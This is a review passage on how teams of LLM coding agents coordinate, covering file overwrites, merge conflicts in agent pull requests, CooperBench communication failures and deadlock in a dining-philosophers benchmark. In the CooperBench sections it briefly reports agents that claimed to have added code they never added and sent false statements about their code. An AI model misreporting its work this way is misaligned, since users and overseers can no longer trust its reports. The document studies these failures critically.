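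Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks, ten times each. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks made the results far more reliable, but the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other. With version checks, agents were slower than if they had worked one after the other (0.93 times as fast) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With CoAgent, they were 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens, though in five of the 100 runs an agent dismissed a notification that mattered. The researchers designed every pair of tasks to collide, so these figures show the overhead of each method when collisions are common. Locks and version checks would add much less overhead if there were few collisions.

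Software is easier to copy than a live cluster, so each agent can work on its own copy. Geng and Neubig (2026) tested this approach in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. A manager agent divided a project among several engineer agents and merged their finished work, and any engineer whose change caused a conflict had to resolve it. The paper compared this setup with a team that shared one folder, where the manager told the engineers to keep to separate files. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were tested on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers in code, and Commit0-Lite, which asks them to write Python libraries.

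| Score (%) | One agent | Team, shared folder | Team, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Telling agents to keep their work separate helped on Commit0-Lite, where the files already existed and the manager could see how they depended on one another. On PaperBench, the manager had to work out the structure on its own, and the team with a shared folder did slightly worse than a single agent.

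Separate copies improved the results but didn't save time. The team took 2,080 seconds on PaperBench, compared with 1,804 for one agent, at about twice the cost. On Commit0-Lite it took 1,583 seconds, compared with 693, at more than four times the cost. The engineers worked in parallel, but the manager had to merge and test their changes one at a time. People who run several coding agents report a similar problem. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants divided work so that their agents would not change each other's output. One participant who had let agents' work overlap found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

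### Assigning tasks or letting agents choose

If dividing the work among agents prevents overwrites, it matters who divides it. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams that assigned their own tasks with teams whose tasks were divided by a program in advance. Each team had one to five agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

Each team worked on one of three coding projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data, or a program for drawing vector graphics. Every project had 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one Python function in its own file. The researchers made three versions of each project. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain in which each needed the one before, and the other 10 were independent. In the highly serial version, the chain had 16 subtasks. They ran each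 combination five times.

They judged the teams' speed against Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the most that extra workers can speed up a fixed job. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel and there are *n* workers, the maximum speedup is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes, and 54 of those minutes are work that can be divided (*p* = 0.9). Five agents need at least 6 + 54/5 = 16.8 minutes, so the speedup is at most 60/16.8, or about 3.57. Even with unlimited agents, the speedup can't exceed 10, because the remaining 6 minutes can't be divided. Amdahl's law assumes that workers spend no time waiting, talking or repeating each other's work.

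Pre-assigned teams gained most on the highly parallel projects and almost nothing on the highly serial ones, as the law predicts. Self-assigned teams were usually slower than a single agent.

| Median result | Pre-assigned | Self-assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Agents in self-assigned teams wrote to the same file at the same time, replaced files that teammates had written in earlier rounds, and started work on functions before their dependencies were ready. Every subtask had its own file, so two agents needed to write to the same file only if they were doing the same subtask. In the first round of one run, all three Gemini agents announced that they had claimed the same number-formatting function. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

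The software locked files so that two agents couldn't write to the same one at once. Mieczkowski and colleagues don't explain how agents still overwrote each other's changes, but a lock held only during the save would not have stopped an agent from replacing a teammate's finished file.

The tests failed while the agents were still working, so the failures are not bugs in the finished programs. Each test run covered the whole project, so some failures may have come from functions that nobody had finished. Still, self-assigned teams had more failures with all three models.

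Self-assigned teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. Five agents that all talk to each other form ten pairs, whereas a central coordinator needs only one channel per agent. The self-assigned teams had more idle rounds too, in which an agent sent messages but completed no work. One Claude agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked on task 5, although it had already written the code for tasks 6 to 16. Idle agents still used tokens, and in one Gemini run, 45% of replies contributed nothing, including several that congratulated a teammate on finishing a task.

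To compare token use with speed, the researchers divided a team's token use by a single agent's and subtracted the team's speedup. A team that used three times the tokens to work twice as fast would score 1. The median was 0.02 for pre-assigned teams and 1.17 for self-assigned teams. On the highly serial projects, however, even pre-assigned teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speedup of only 1.13.

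Self-assignment did reduce delays from slow agents. The slowest agent in each round took a median of 1.42 seconds longer than the average in self-assigned teams, and 2.64 seconds longer in pre-assigned ones. When an agent is slow, its teammates can take over unclaimed work, but with fixed assignments they have to wait. This advantage was too small to make up for the time that self-assigned teams lost in other ways. It could matter more in projects where one task unexpectedly takes hours.

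The speedups cover only teams that finished, which favors self-assigned teams. Some of these teams ran out of rounds, which never happened to pre-assigned teams. The researchers repeated those runs, 91 times in all, and excluded any that still failed. Finishing also didn't guarantee working code from either kind of team, because the software accepted an agent's report that a task was done without checking the tests.

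In other respects, the experiment's design favours pre-assignment. The subtasks were small, and the program that divided them knew every dependency in advance and could give a whole chain to one agent. In most real projects someone has to discover the dependencies, and may get them wrong. Geng and Neubig describe two runs on the same library in which the manager agent had to discover them. The team passed 34.3% of the tests when the manager assigned a file that many others depended on, and 8.7% when it never assigned that file. Mieczkowski and colleagues also used identical agents in every team, so their results don't show whether agents with different strengths would choose tasks more sensibly.

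### Merge conflicts in public projects

Coding agents usually submit their work to public projects as pull requests, proposed changes that the project can review before merging. Studies of these pull requests count the collisions that Git detects. They don't count changes that agents silently lose in shared folders, and those losses may leave no record.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tried to merge 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents into their intended projects and found that 27.67% conflicted with the project's current code. The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. The study included only pull requests that the projects had not merged, which may make conflicts look more common than they are overall. It also did not compare the agents with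 human programmers working on the same projects.

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) looked specifically for conflicts between two agents' contributions, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another one in the same project. The researchers then tried to merge 716 pairs, one from each project in their sample. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding product and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

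Subramanian and colleagues later found only weak evidence that pairs of agents built by different companies work together worse than pairs from the same company. They compared the two kinds of pair within 60 projects that had both. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Some of the original gap may therefore reflect the kinds of project that use several products.

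Most conflicts were in source code, and many involved more than a few lines. In 26.8% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues recorded, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. In another 15.1%, the two agents had created files with the same name but different contents. The agents in these projects were not necessarily working as a team, so these rates are better evidence about uncoordinated agents than about teams that divide their work.

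Merge conflicts can occur even when agents edit separate files. In 79 of the 167 conflicts that Subramanian and colleagues analysed (47.3%), the two pull requests had no edited file in common. This can happen when agents start from different versions of a project. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits a file. On Tuesday someone else changes the same file, and on Wednesday agent B starts from the updated project. B never edits the file, but its copy contains Tuesday's change, which conflicts with A's. The researchers could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged without conflict.

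Agents could avoid overlapping by working one at a time, but that is slow. In a simulation based on records of 97 projects, Subramanian and colleagues found that handling one pull request at a time eliminated all overlaps in edited files but lengthened the work by 167% in the median project. Delaying only the pull requests that a program predicted would overlap eliminated 91.7% of overlaps and lengthened the work by 65%. Checking whether two finished changes conflict takes a median of only 0.02 seconds, so a team can check every pair before merging, but by then the agents have already done the work.

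## Why does talking to each other not solve the problem?

Agents could avoid much of this wasted work by telling each other their plans before they start, which ought to be easy when they share a goal. In the driving game, a driver who announces "left" has no reason to lie and the other driver has no reason to doubt her, so one message raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.

This reasoning assumes that the first driver's message is about the choice that matters, that it arrives before the other driver acts, that the other driver acts on it, and that the first driver does what she announced. These conditions are easy to meet when there is one choice with two options. But a programmer who adds a feature makes dozens of small choices, such as what to call a function or what it does by default, and often can't tell in advance which of them will matter to a colleague.

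### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents manage this on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source projects. In each task, two copies of a model each get one feature to add to the same project. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but the researchers chose them to overlap, so both agents often have to change the same function. The researchers also wrote a joint solution for each group of features to make sure they could work together.

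Each agent is responsible for one feature, sees only that feature's description, and works on its own copy of the project. It can't see its partner's code, but it can send messages at any time, and they appear in the partner's next prompt. Both agents are told in their instructions that their work will end up in one program and that they must prevent conflicts. When both have finished, the evaluation software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. The features are compatible, so neither agent has to give anything up for the other to succeed.

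For comparison, a single agent gets both descriptions and does all the work.

| Tasks completed | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |
| All five | 31.9% | 17.1% | 46% |

Khatua and colleagues summarize these results with figures that don't quite agree. For the two leading models, they round the pairs' success rate to 25% and call it about half the single-agent rate, which is close. Their original abstract gives an average drop of 30%, but their own counts show a larger one. Across all five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, a drop of 46%. The average of the five models' drops is 43%, and the researchers' own adjustment for task difficulty gives 41%.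 In the version they presented at a conference in October 2026, they changed the abstract's figure to "at least 30%", which fits all of these results.

A single agent has the advantage of reading both descriptions, but two results in the conference version count against the split itself as the explanation for the gap. Pairs of human developers solved about nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. Pairs of the best models also failed about half the time even when each agent was able to build its own feature alone.

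Adding agents lowered the success rate on 46 tasks from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would happen even without worse coordination if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If features failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply 56.8% for three and 47.1% for four. The measured rates are lower, so the larger teams probably also had more trouble fitting their work together. However, the tasks came from only three groups of features, and the high success rate for two agents shows that they were easier than most.

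### Agreeing on where but not on what

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with messaging switched off, and success barely changed. How the software merges the two agents' changes helps explain why. It first tries an ordinary Git merge. If the result fails, it keeps both agents' lines wherever they clash, and as a last resort it uses a small model trained to clean up trivial conflicts.

| Tasks completed by pairs | No messages | Messages |
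|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary merge only | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5, after all repairs | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary merge only | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after all repairs | 27.3% | 25.9% |

With an ordinary merge, messages helped both models. This advantage disappeared after the repairs, which let many of the pairs that hadn't talked succeed. The merging software could do most of what the agents achieved by talking. A project that relies on ordinary Git merges would therefore benefit more from messages than the headline result suggests.

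Agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing on who edits which lines, but to pass the tests they also have to agree on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues call these spatial and semantic coordination, and found that agents were much better at the first. Pairs ran into conflicts in 29.4% of runs when an agent stated a plan in its first message, and in 51.5% when neither did. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often (33 times per run, compared with 23) and asked fewer questions for each plan they stated. The researchers didn't control which agents planned early, so early planning may partly be a sign of a more capable model. The pattern did hold in seven of eight bands of task difficulty.

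Agents can agree on where to edit code and still miss a disagreement about what the code should do, as happened in one failed run. The agents were working on Jinja, a tool that fills in text templates, and had to change a function that groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, to control whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same. Agent 2 had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. Agent 1 correctly said that `case_sensitive` should be off by default. Agent 2 put both options into its own version to avoid a merge conflict, and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

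Khatua and colleagues suggest that one clear message about the default would have prevented this. Perhaps it would have, but the agents had already sent each other enough information to spot the mistake.

### How conversations break down

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and assigned a main cause to each.

In 42% of the failures, one agent explained what it was doing and the other worked as if it weren't doing it. For example, an agent said it would call its partner's function `get_global_filters()`, and the partner said exactly where the related code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as if that code would never exist. The researchers call this a failure of expectation.

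Another 32% were failures of commitment. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26%, communication failed. For example, when one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer, both agents went ahead on their own assumptions.

With only 50 runs, the proportions are rough. But in the first two groups, which make up about three-quarters of the total, the agents had told each other their plans, so a faster or clearer channel would probably not have saved most of those runs.

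Agents also filled the channel with repeated status reports and false statements about their code, spending up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from the university institute that helped fund the study, describes one agent warning its partner not to add a section of code because that would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. Its copy of that part contained an error, which ended up in the merged program. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, told Stanford HAI that he had expected models that speak English to coordinate more closely, but their fluency often hid the failures.

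Khatua and colleagues suggest that the failures of expectation may occur because developers train models to require evidence before accepting a claim. That training is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy can't check a message like "I added the handler at line 50", so it may go on treating the handler as missing. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, though it fits what the successful pairs did. They gave exact line ranges, confirmed the division of work on both sides, or offered the partner a choice between two fully specified plans. Statements like these are specific enough for a partner to hold an agent to them without seeing its code.

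A good warning doesn't help if it comes after the work has started. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents that get no help, get warnings while they work, or follow a schedule made beforehand. In a live test with Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate was zero both without help and with warnings, and 100% with the schedule. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the schedule raised the success rate from zero to 60%. The paper introduces both the scheduling software and the test, so the test scenarios may favor the software.

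### Which of these failures are nobody's fault?

In many of the failed CooperBench runs, one agent is at fault. An agent that reports work it hasn't done has made an individual error, and it could make the same false report to a user when working alone. The agent that copied its partner's code despite a warning is also at fault. Blame is harder to assign for the unanswered question, because one agent failed to reply and the other went ahead without a reply.

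Agents can describe their work to each other and still produce designs that are each sensible on their own but don't fit together. In one run, agent A added functions for registering text filters, while agent B rewrote a nearby class in another style. Both described their changes, and B wrongly expected them to merge cleanly. Git reported no conflict, but A's functions were missing from the merged program.

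*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around cases like this, with 155 pairs of requests from two imaginary developers who each have their own agent. In 85 of the pairs, the two requests call for different changes to the same piece of code. For example, one developer wants to choose which fields a program prints and the other wants compact output, but the obvious way to add either option uses the same position in a command. The researchers checked that a reference solution to each request passes its own tests, that the two solutions fail when Git merges them, and that some other solution satisfies both requests. Two agents that don't know about each other can therefore each solve their own task correctly and still produce code that fails when merged.

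A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62% of these pairs, and two agents unaware of each other solved 16%. In the other 70 pairs, where the agents had to agree on an interface, the figures were 86% and 57%. Telling agents that they had a partner didn't help significantly. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually raised the right subjects, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

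The clearest cases where agents fail and none is at fault occur when the agents don't know about each other. Once they can talk, a reviewer can usually find a question that nobody asked or an agreement that somebody broke. Faulting an agent for not asking can be too harsh, because an agent that checked every default and function name with its partner would get little else done, and which question mattered is often obvious only afterwards.

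Talking can't prevent every failure. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if at least one action is valid in every situation consistent with what it has seen. Agents can pool what they have seen by talking, but if the pooled facts still fit several situations that call for different actions, more talk can't help. If there are *k* such situations and no action is valid in more than one, even the best guess succeeds only one time in *k*.

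Heng tested this with a log of changes to a shared setting. The log was missing its last event, which left three possible current values for the setting. With longer reasoning, extra reviewers or majority votes, the model got between 12 and 17 of 40 cases right, which was not significantly better than guessing. When given one sentence stating the missing event, it got all 40 right. An agent that guesses wrong in such a case is at fault only if it could have looked up the missing fact or declined to act.

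### Hidden requirements and newer models

In CooperBench, the two feature descriptions together should contain everything the agents need. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions with the hidden tests and rejected 183 of the 652 pairs. One description names an option `compress`, but the tests call it `compression`. Another asks for error handling, but the tests accept only the exact words "Editing failed". The agents could not have discovered these requirements by talking to each other. In one pair, the two descriptions contradict each other. The agents could have noticed this by comparing them, but they could not have resolved it.

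These flaws lower the scores of single agents as well as pairs. Du and colleagues recalculated the results of GPT-5.5, a newer model that the benchmark's team had tested in three arrangements. In the first, two equal partners could send messages and share code through Git. In the third, one of the two agents led the work and merged the result, and both used a shared task list and folder.

| GPT-5.5, tasks completed | All 652 pairs | 469 pairs left after the audit |
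|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Lead and member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Removing the disputed pairs raises every score but leaves the order unchanged, and the gap between one agent and two equal partners widens slightly. Du and colleagues did the audit while testing their own system, which had passed only 21 of the rejected pairs, so the exclusions favor that system. A single GPT-5.5 agent passed 51 of the rejected pairs, so they were not all impossible. Human pairs solved nine tasks in ten, which would be very unlikely if more than a quarter of the tasks were unfair, so either they worked on a better selection of tasks or some of the rejections are too strict.

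Two GPT-5.5 agents working as equals came much closer to matching a single agent than two GPT-5 agents did, but they could see each other's code. ProKil (2026), in *docs*, a test report in the benchmark's code repository, separated the effect of messages from that of shared code on a subset of 50 pairs. With messages alone, two GPT-5.5 agents completed 26% of the pairs, compared with 48% for one agent. With shared Git as well, they completed 56%. With only messages, GPT-5.5 agents were therefore about as far behind a single agent as GPT-5 agents had been, though this test used fewer tasks and different agent software. Two agents with shared Git probably beat the single agent by chance. The CooperBench team (2026) later reported the opposite order for 50 pairs, with 27 completed by one agent and 25 by two, and a single agent also did better on the full set.

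Sharing code caused other problems. In 32% of the pairs that used Git, both agents submitted identical changes. Sometimes they had combined their work perfectly, and sometimes one feature had replaced the other. When these pairs failed, the merged code usually didn't run. ProKil also describes an early trial in which two agents ticked off all five items on their task list, downloaded each other's code, and then submitted their own work without merging it. Once new instructions required merging, the agents did merge, and their code passed 33 of 34 tests.

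Other models show the same gap. Du and colleagues gave 47 pairs to Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26, and two agents working as equal partners completed 13. Using the researchers' own system, in which agents propose working rules and software enforces them, two agents completed 28. This shows that two agents can make up the loss, but a difference of two pairs is too small to show that they do better than one.

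The loss comes almost entirely from tasks where the agents' work conflicts. On CooperBench tasks labelled as conflicting, *Claim Plane* (2026) reports 3 successes in 45 runs when agents worked at the same time and 27 in 45 when they took turns. On the other tasks, both arrangements succeeded in 18 of 45 runs. Taking turns let the second agent build on code that already existed.

*CooperAgents* (2026), from the CooperBench team, reports a similar result on 14 closely connected tasks. Two agents completed 8 when they worked in turn and handed over a written contract, compared with 5 for a single agent. Agents that had contracts but worked at the same time completed 3, and agents that only divided the work completed 2. With so few tasks, the lead over a single agent could be chance. The team had not yet found a way for agents to work at the same time that did better than having one wait for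 the other.

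## Why do agents deadlock, and what prevents it?

Waiting for another agent works as long as that agent can finish. In a deadlock, none of the agents can finish, because each holds something another needs and keeps it while waiting.

The standard illustration of deadlock comes from Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, in which five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat spaghetti. A hungry philosopher picks up the left fork, then the right, eats, and puts both back. This usually works, but if all five get hungry at the same moment, each takes the left fork and none remain on the table. Each then waits for a fork that a neighbour will not put down before eating.

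All five followed a sensible routine, and a philosopher dining alone would never have got stuck.

### Four conditions, and how to break them

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

1. Exclusive use: only one agent at a time can have a given resource.
2. Holding while waiting: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
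3. No forced release: nobody can take a resource from an agent that hasn't finished with it.
4. Circular wait: each agent in a closed chain holds something that the next one is waiting for.

Four cars meet all four conditions if they block the corners of a square and each needs the space that the next car occupies. A tow truck would end the jam by forcing one car to give up its space.

A designer can prevent deadlock by ensuring that at least one of the conditions never holds, but every method has a drawback. Exclusive use is hard to give up altogether, since two agents can safely share a file only while neither is changing it. The designer can prevent agents from holding some resources while waiting for others by making each agent request everything it needs at once, as if a philosopher had to take both forks or neither. Coffman and colleagues note that resources may then sit unused for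 long periods. LLM agents also often can't request everything at once, because they discover what they need only as they work.

Another option is to make an agent release the resources it holds whenever the system refuses its next request. This works well when the resources' state is easy to save and restore, but much less well when the agent is halfway through changing a live database.

The fourth remedy is a fixed order of acquisition. The forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table, and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of the two nearby forks first. Four philosophers still start with the same hand as before, but the one between forks 5 and 1 has to start with fork 1, using the other hand. If all five get hungry at once, two of them reach for fork 1 and only one gets it. Fork 5 is still on the table, so the philosopher who holds fork 4 can take it and eat. When that philosopher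 puts both forks down, the next one can eat, and so on.

The same argument works for any number of agents and resources. Under the rule, an agent only waits for a resource with a higher number than any it holds. The agent holding that resource can only be waiting for one with a still higher number. A circle of waiting agents is therefore impossible, because the numbers would have to keep rising and also return to where they started.

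IBM's OS/360 operating system used a fixed order when it started jobs. According to Coffman and colleagues, this did not prevent every deadlock, because programs could also request locks in a way the order did not cover.

The ordering rule works at the table because it makes one philosopher act differently from the others. Lehmann and Rabin prove in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that, under natural assumptions, no deterministic program can guarantee that identical philosophers avoid deadlock. Suppose all five run the same program, start in the same state and move in step. They will always be in the same state as one another, so either all five are eating, which is impossible with five forks, or none of them is. Philosophers can break this pattern by choosing at random which fork to reach for, or by having different seat numbers and a rule for using them. Labels helped the agents in DivvyBench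 divide their targets for the same reason.

### Deadlock, endless yielding and ordinary waiting

Agents can also fail to make progress because they keep giving way to each other. Suppose each philosopher puts the left fork back down if the right one is taken. If all five do this at the same time, and then all pick up their left forks again, they can go on forever without eating. Dijkstra calls this "After you"-"After you" blocking, and the usual name today is livelock. It differs from deadlock in that the agents are busy rather than idle.

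Lyu and colleagues give an example that could easily arise among LLM agents. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. The system notifies each agent when the other changes a number, so that it can correct its own. If both numbers start at 8, both agents write 4. Each then learns that its input has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on without end. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents before they start and notifying only the lower-ranked agent of the other's changes. If the agent setting *x* ranks higher, it writes *x* = 4 once. The other agent then corrects *y* to 2 and stops, which is the same result as if they had worked one after the other.

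Ordinary waiting is different again, because it ends without anyone's help. Deadlock and ordinary waiting both occurred when Lyu and colleagues used locks in the cluster task described earlier, in which agent A repaired services while agent B made a trial copy of one of them. Both agents first inspected the cluster, and the system gave them read locks on what they saw. Several agents can share a read lock, but none of them can change the item until the others release it. After about 16 seconds, B tried to create its copy, but A's lock on the cluster's list of services blocked it. A tried to repair the service that B had read, but B's lock blocked the repair, so neither agent could continue.

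The software detected the circle, undid B's work and restarted B. B soon had to wait again, for one of A's locks, but this time A was working and released the lock when it finished. B spent about 21 seconds suspended and had to repeat everything it had done.

Software can distinguish deadlock from ordinary waiting by recording which agent is waiting for which. In *SyncPlan* (2026), an LLM coordinator writes plans that include steps where one agent waits for another. At every frame of the simulation, the software draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, the agents are in deadlock and the coordinator writes a new plan. If they lead to an agent that is still working, the others only have to keep waiting.

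This check misses some failures. If the arrows lead to an agent that has crashed, or that has forgotten to release its lock as Cursor's agents sometimes did, the others may wait forever without a loop. A time limit on locks would catch that. Livelock doesn't create a lasting loop either, so a monitor has to look for repeated activity without progress. For instance, Lyu and colleagues ended a run as a failure if the same agent had to restart five times in a row.

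Breaking a deadlock can create another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes groups of robots in which changing who waits for whom causes a new deadlock, and resolving that one brings back the original.

### Language models at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari turned the dinner into a test for LLM agents called *DPBench*. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. It sees its own state and whether the forks on either side are free, but not the rest of the table. After a meal, the forks return to the table automatically and the agent is hungry again. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. The standard instructions explain what a deadlock is and tell the agents to avoid it, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly.

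In the simultaneous version, all the agents act on the same snapshot of the table, and if two reach for the same fork, the agent with the lower number gets it. In the sequential version, they act one at a time, and each sees the results of earlier choices. The software records a deadlock and ends the episode when every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork.

The table shows results for five agents that could not exchange messages. The researchers ran 20 episodes per setting for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, and 30 for the other models.

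| | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlocks, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random play | 13.3% | 0.303 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes and random play in 4 of 30, which is too few episodes to tell such close rates apart. The other four models deadlocked clearly more often than random play. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to the agents reasoning alike and therefore acting alike.

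In one episode, three GPT-5.2 agents each found both forks free and decided to take the right one first, reasoning that a consistent order helps. Each got one fork, and the episode ended in deadlock. Their plan was close to the textbook remedy, but a fixed order works only if it ranks the forks themselves, and "my right fork" is a different fork for every agent.

The three leading models served more meals per step than random play, despite their deadlocks. However, the score divides meals by the number of steps the episode lasted, and a deadlock ends the episode, so a group that works fast and then deadlocks can outscore one that keeps working and serves more meals. For example, a group that serves four meals in eight steps and then gets stuck scores 0.5, while a group that serves 12 meals in the full 30 steps scores 0.4.

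The sequential results are weaker evidence of skill than they look, since random play didn't deadlock either. Taking turns doesn't remove any of the four conditions for deadlock. If five agents take their left forks one after another, they still end up in a circular wait, unless the last one notices that its right fork is gone and doesn't take its left.

It is also doubtful that all the sequential failures were deadlocks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the rates for Claude and Grok to a tendency to choose "wait" in this version, but agents that wait while forks are free are not in a circular wait. The revised paper counts some episodes that run out of time as deadlocks, but describes the rule inconsistently. The rule cannot count every episode that reaches the time limit, because every episode without a deadlock reaches it.

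The test for a circle is also strict because the software ends the episode as soon as it detects one, even though an agent holding one fork could put it down at the next step. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents get into a circle, but not how often they would have gotten out on their own.

### What helped Gemini 2.5 Flash

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often, with five agents acting simultaneously in every run. They ran 30 episodes with the standard setup and with one round of messages, and 20 with each of the other changes.

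| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| Instructions without the goals | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait sometimes | 0% | 0.275 |
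| Ordering rule | 0% | 0.733 |

Timing probably explains most of the difference between one round of messages and three. With one round, an agent sends its message as it acts, so its neighbours read "I will take my left fork" when the fork is already taken. With three rounds, the agents exchange plans and replies before any of them acts. In the paper's first version, one round coincided with more deadlocks for GPT-5.2 (65%, up from 25%), and its agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time.

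Under the ordering rule, agents with even seat numbers take the right fork first and agents with odd seat numbers take the left. Every agent can hold exactly one fork only if all of them hold their left forks or all hold their right forks, and the rule makes both impossible. The groups served 22 meals in 30 steps in all 20 episodes, which suggests that the agents followed the rule mechanically. They served more meals than under any other change, but shared them less equally than under any other change that prevented most deadlocks.

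Agents can avoid deadlock and still perform poorly. The agents that were told to wait some of the time never deadlocked, but they served slightly fewer meals than agents that played at random.

### Does the protocol decide the outcome?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, meaning the rules on who may act or speak and when, determines whether agents deadlock. The message experiment is good evidence that it can, because the deadlock rate fell from 86.7% with one round to zero with three, using the same model.

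But these changes were tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve. Three rounds of messages might do little for GPT-5.2, whose deadlock rate was already close to that of random play. The choice of model also matters, since rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models under the same protocol.

Instructions also affect whether agents deadlock. Advising agents to predict what their neighbours would do worked almost as well as giving them three rounds of messages, without any change to the protocol. Prediction worked poorly when agents in DivvyBench had to split up, but this advice also told agents to choose an action that would be safe even if their neighbours reasoned the same way, and to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab.

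Deadlock was also much less common with more agents. When the group grew from five agents to ten, Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90% of episodes to 10%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 76.7% to 16.7%. This doesn't show that larger groups coordinate better, because random players, which have no coordination skill, also deadlocked less in larger groups. They deadlocked in roughly 60% of episodes with three agents, 13.3% with five and none with ten.

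Part of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose all *N* forks are on the table, and each agent independently reaches left with probability *p* and right otherwise. Everyone gets exactly one fork only if all of them reach the same way, which happens with probability

*p*ᴺ + (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the agents toss fair coins, the chance of a full circle, with every agent reaching the same way, is 25% for three agents, 6.25% for five and 0.2% for ten. If each agent reaches left nine times out of ten, the chance is 59% for five and 35% for ten. An episode contains many such moments, so the formula doesn't predict the benchmark's rates. Under the formula, though, a full circle gets rarer as the number of agents grows, unless the agents are exactly alike.

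### Files, tools and accounts

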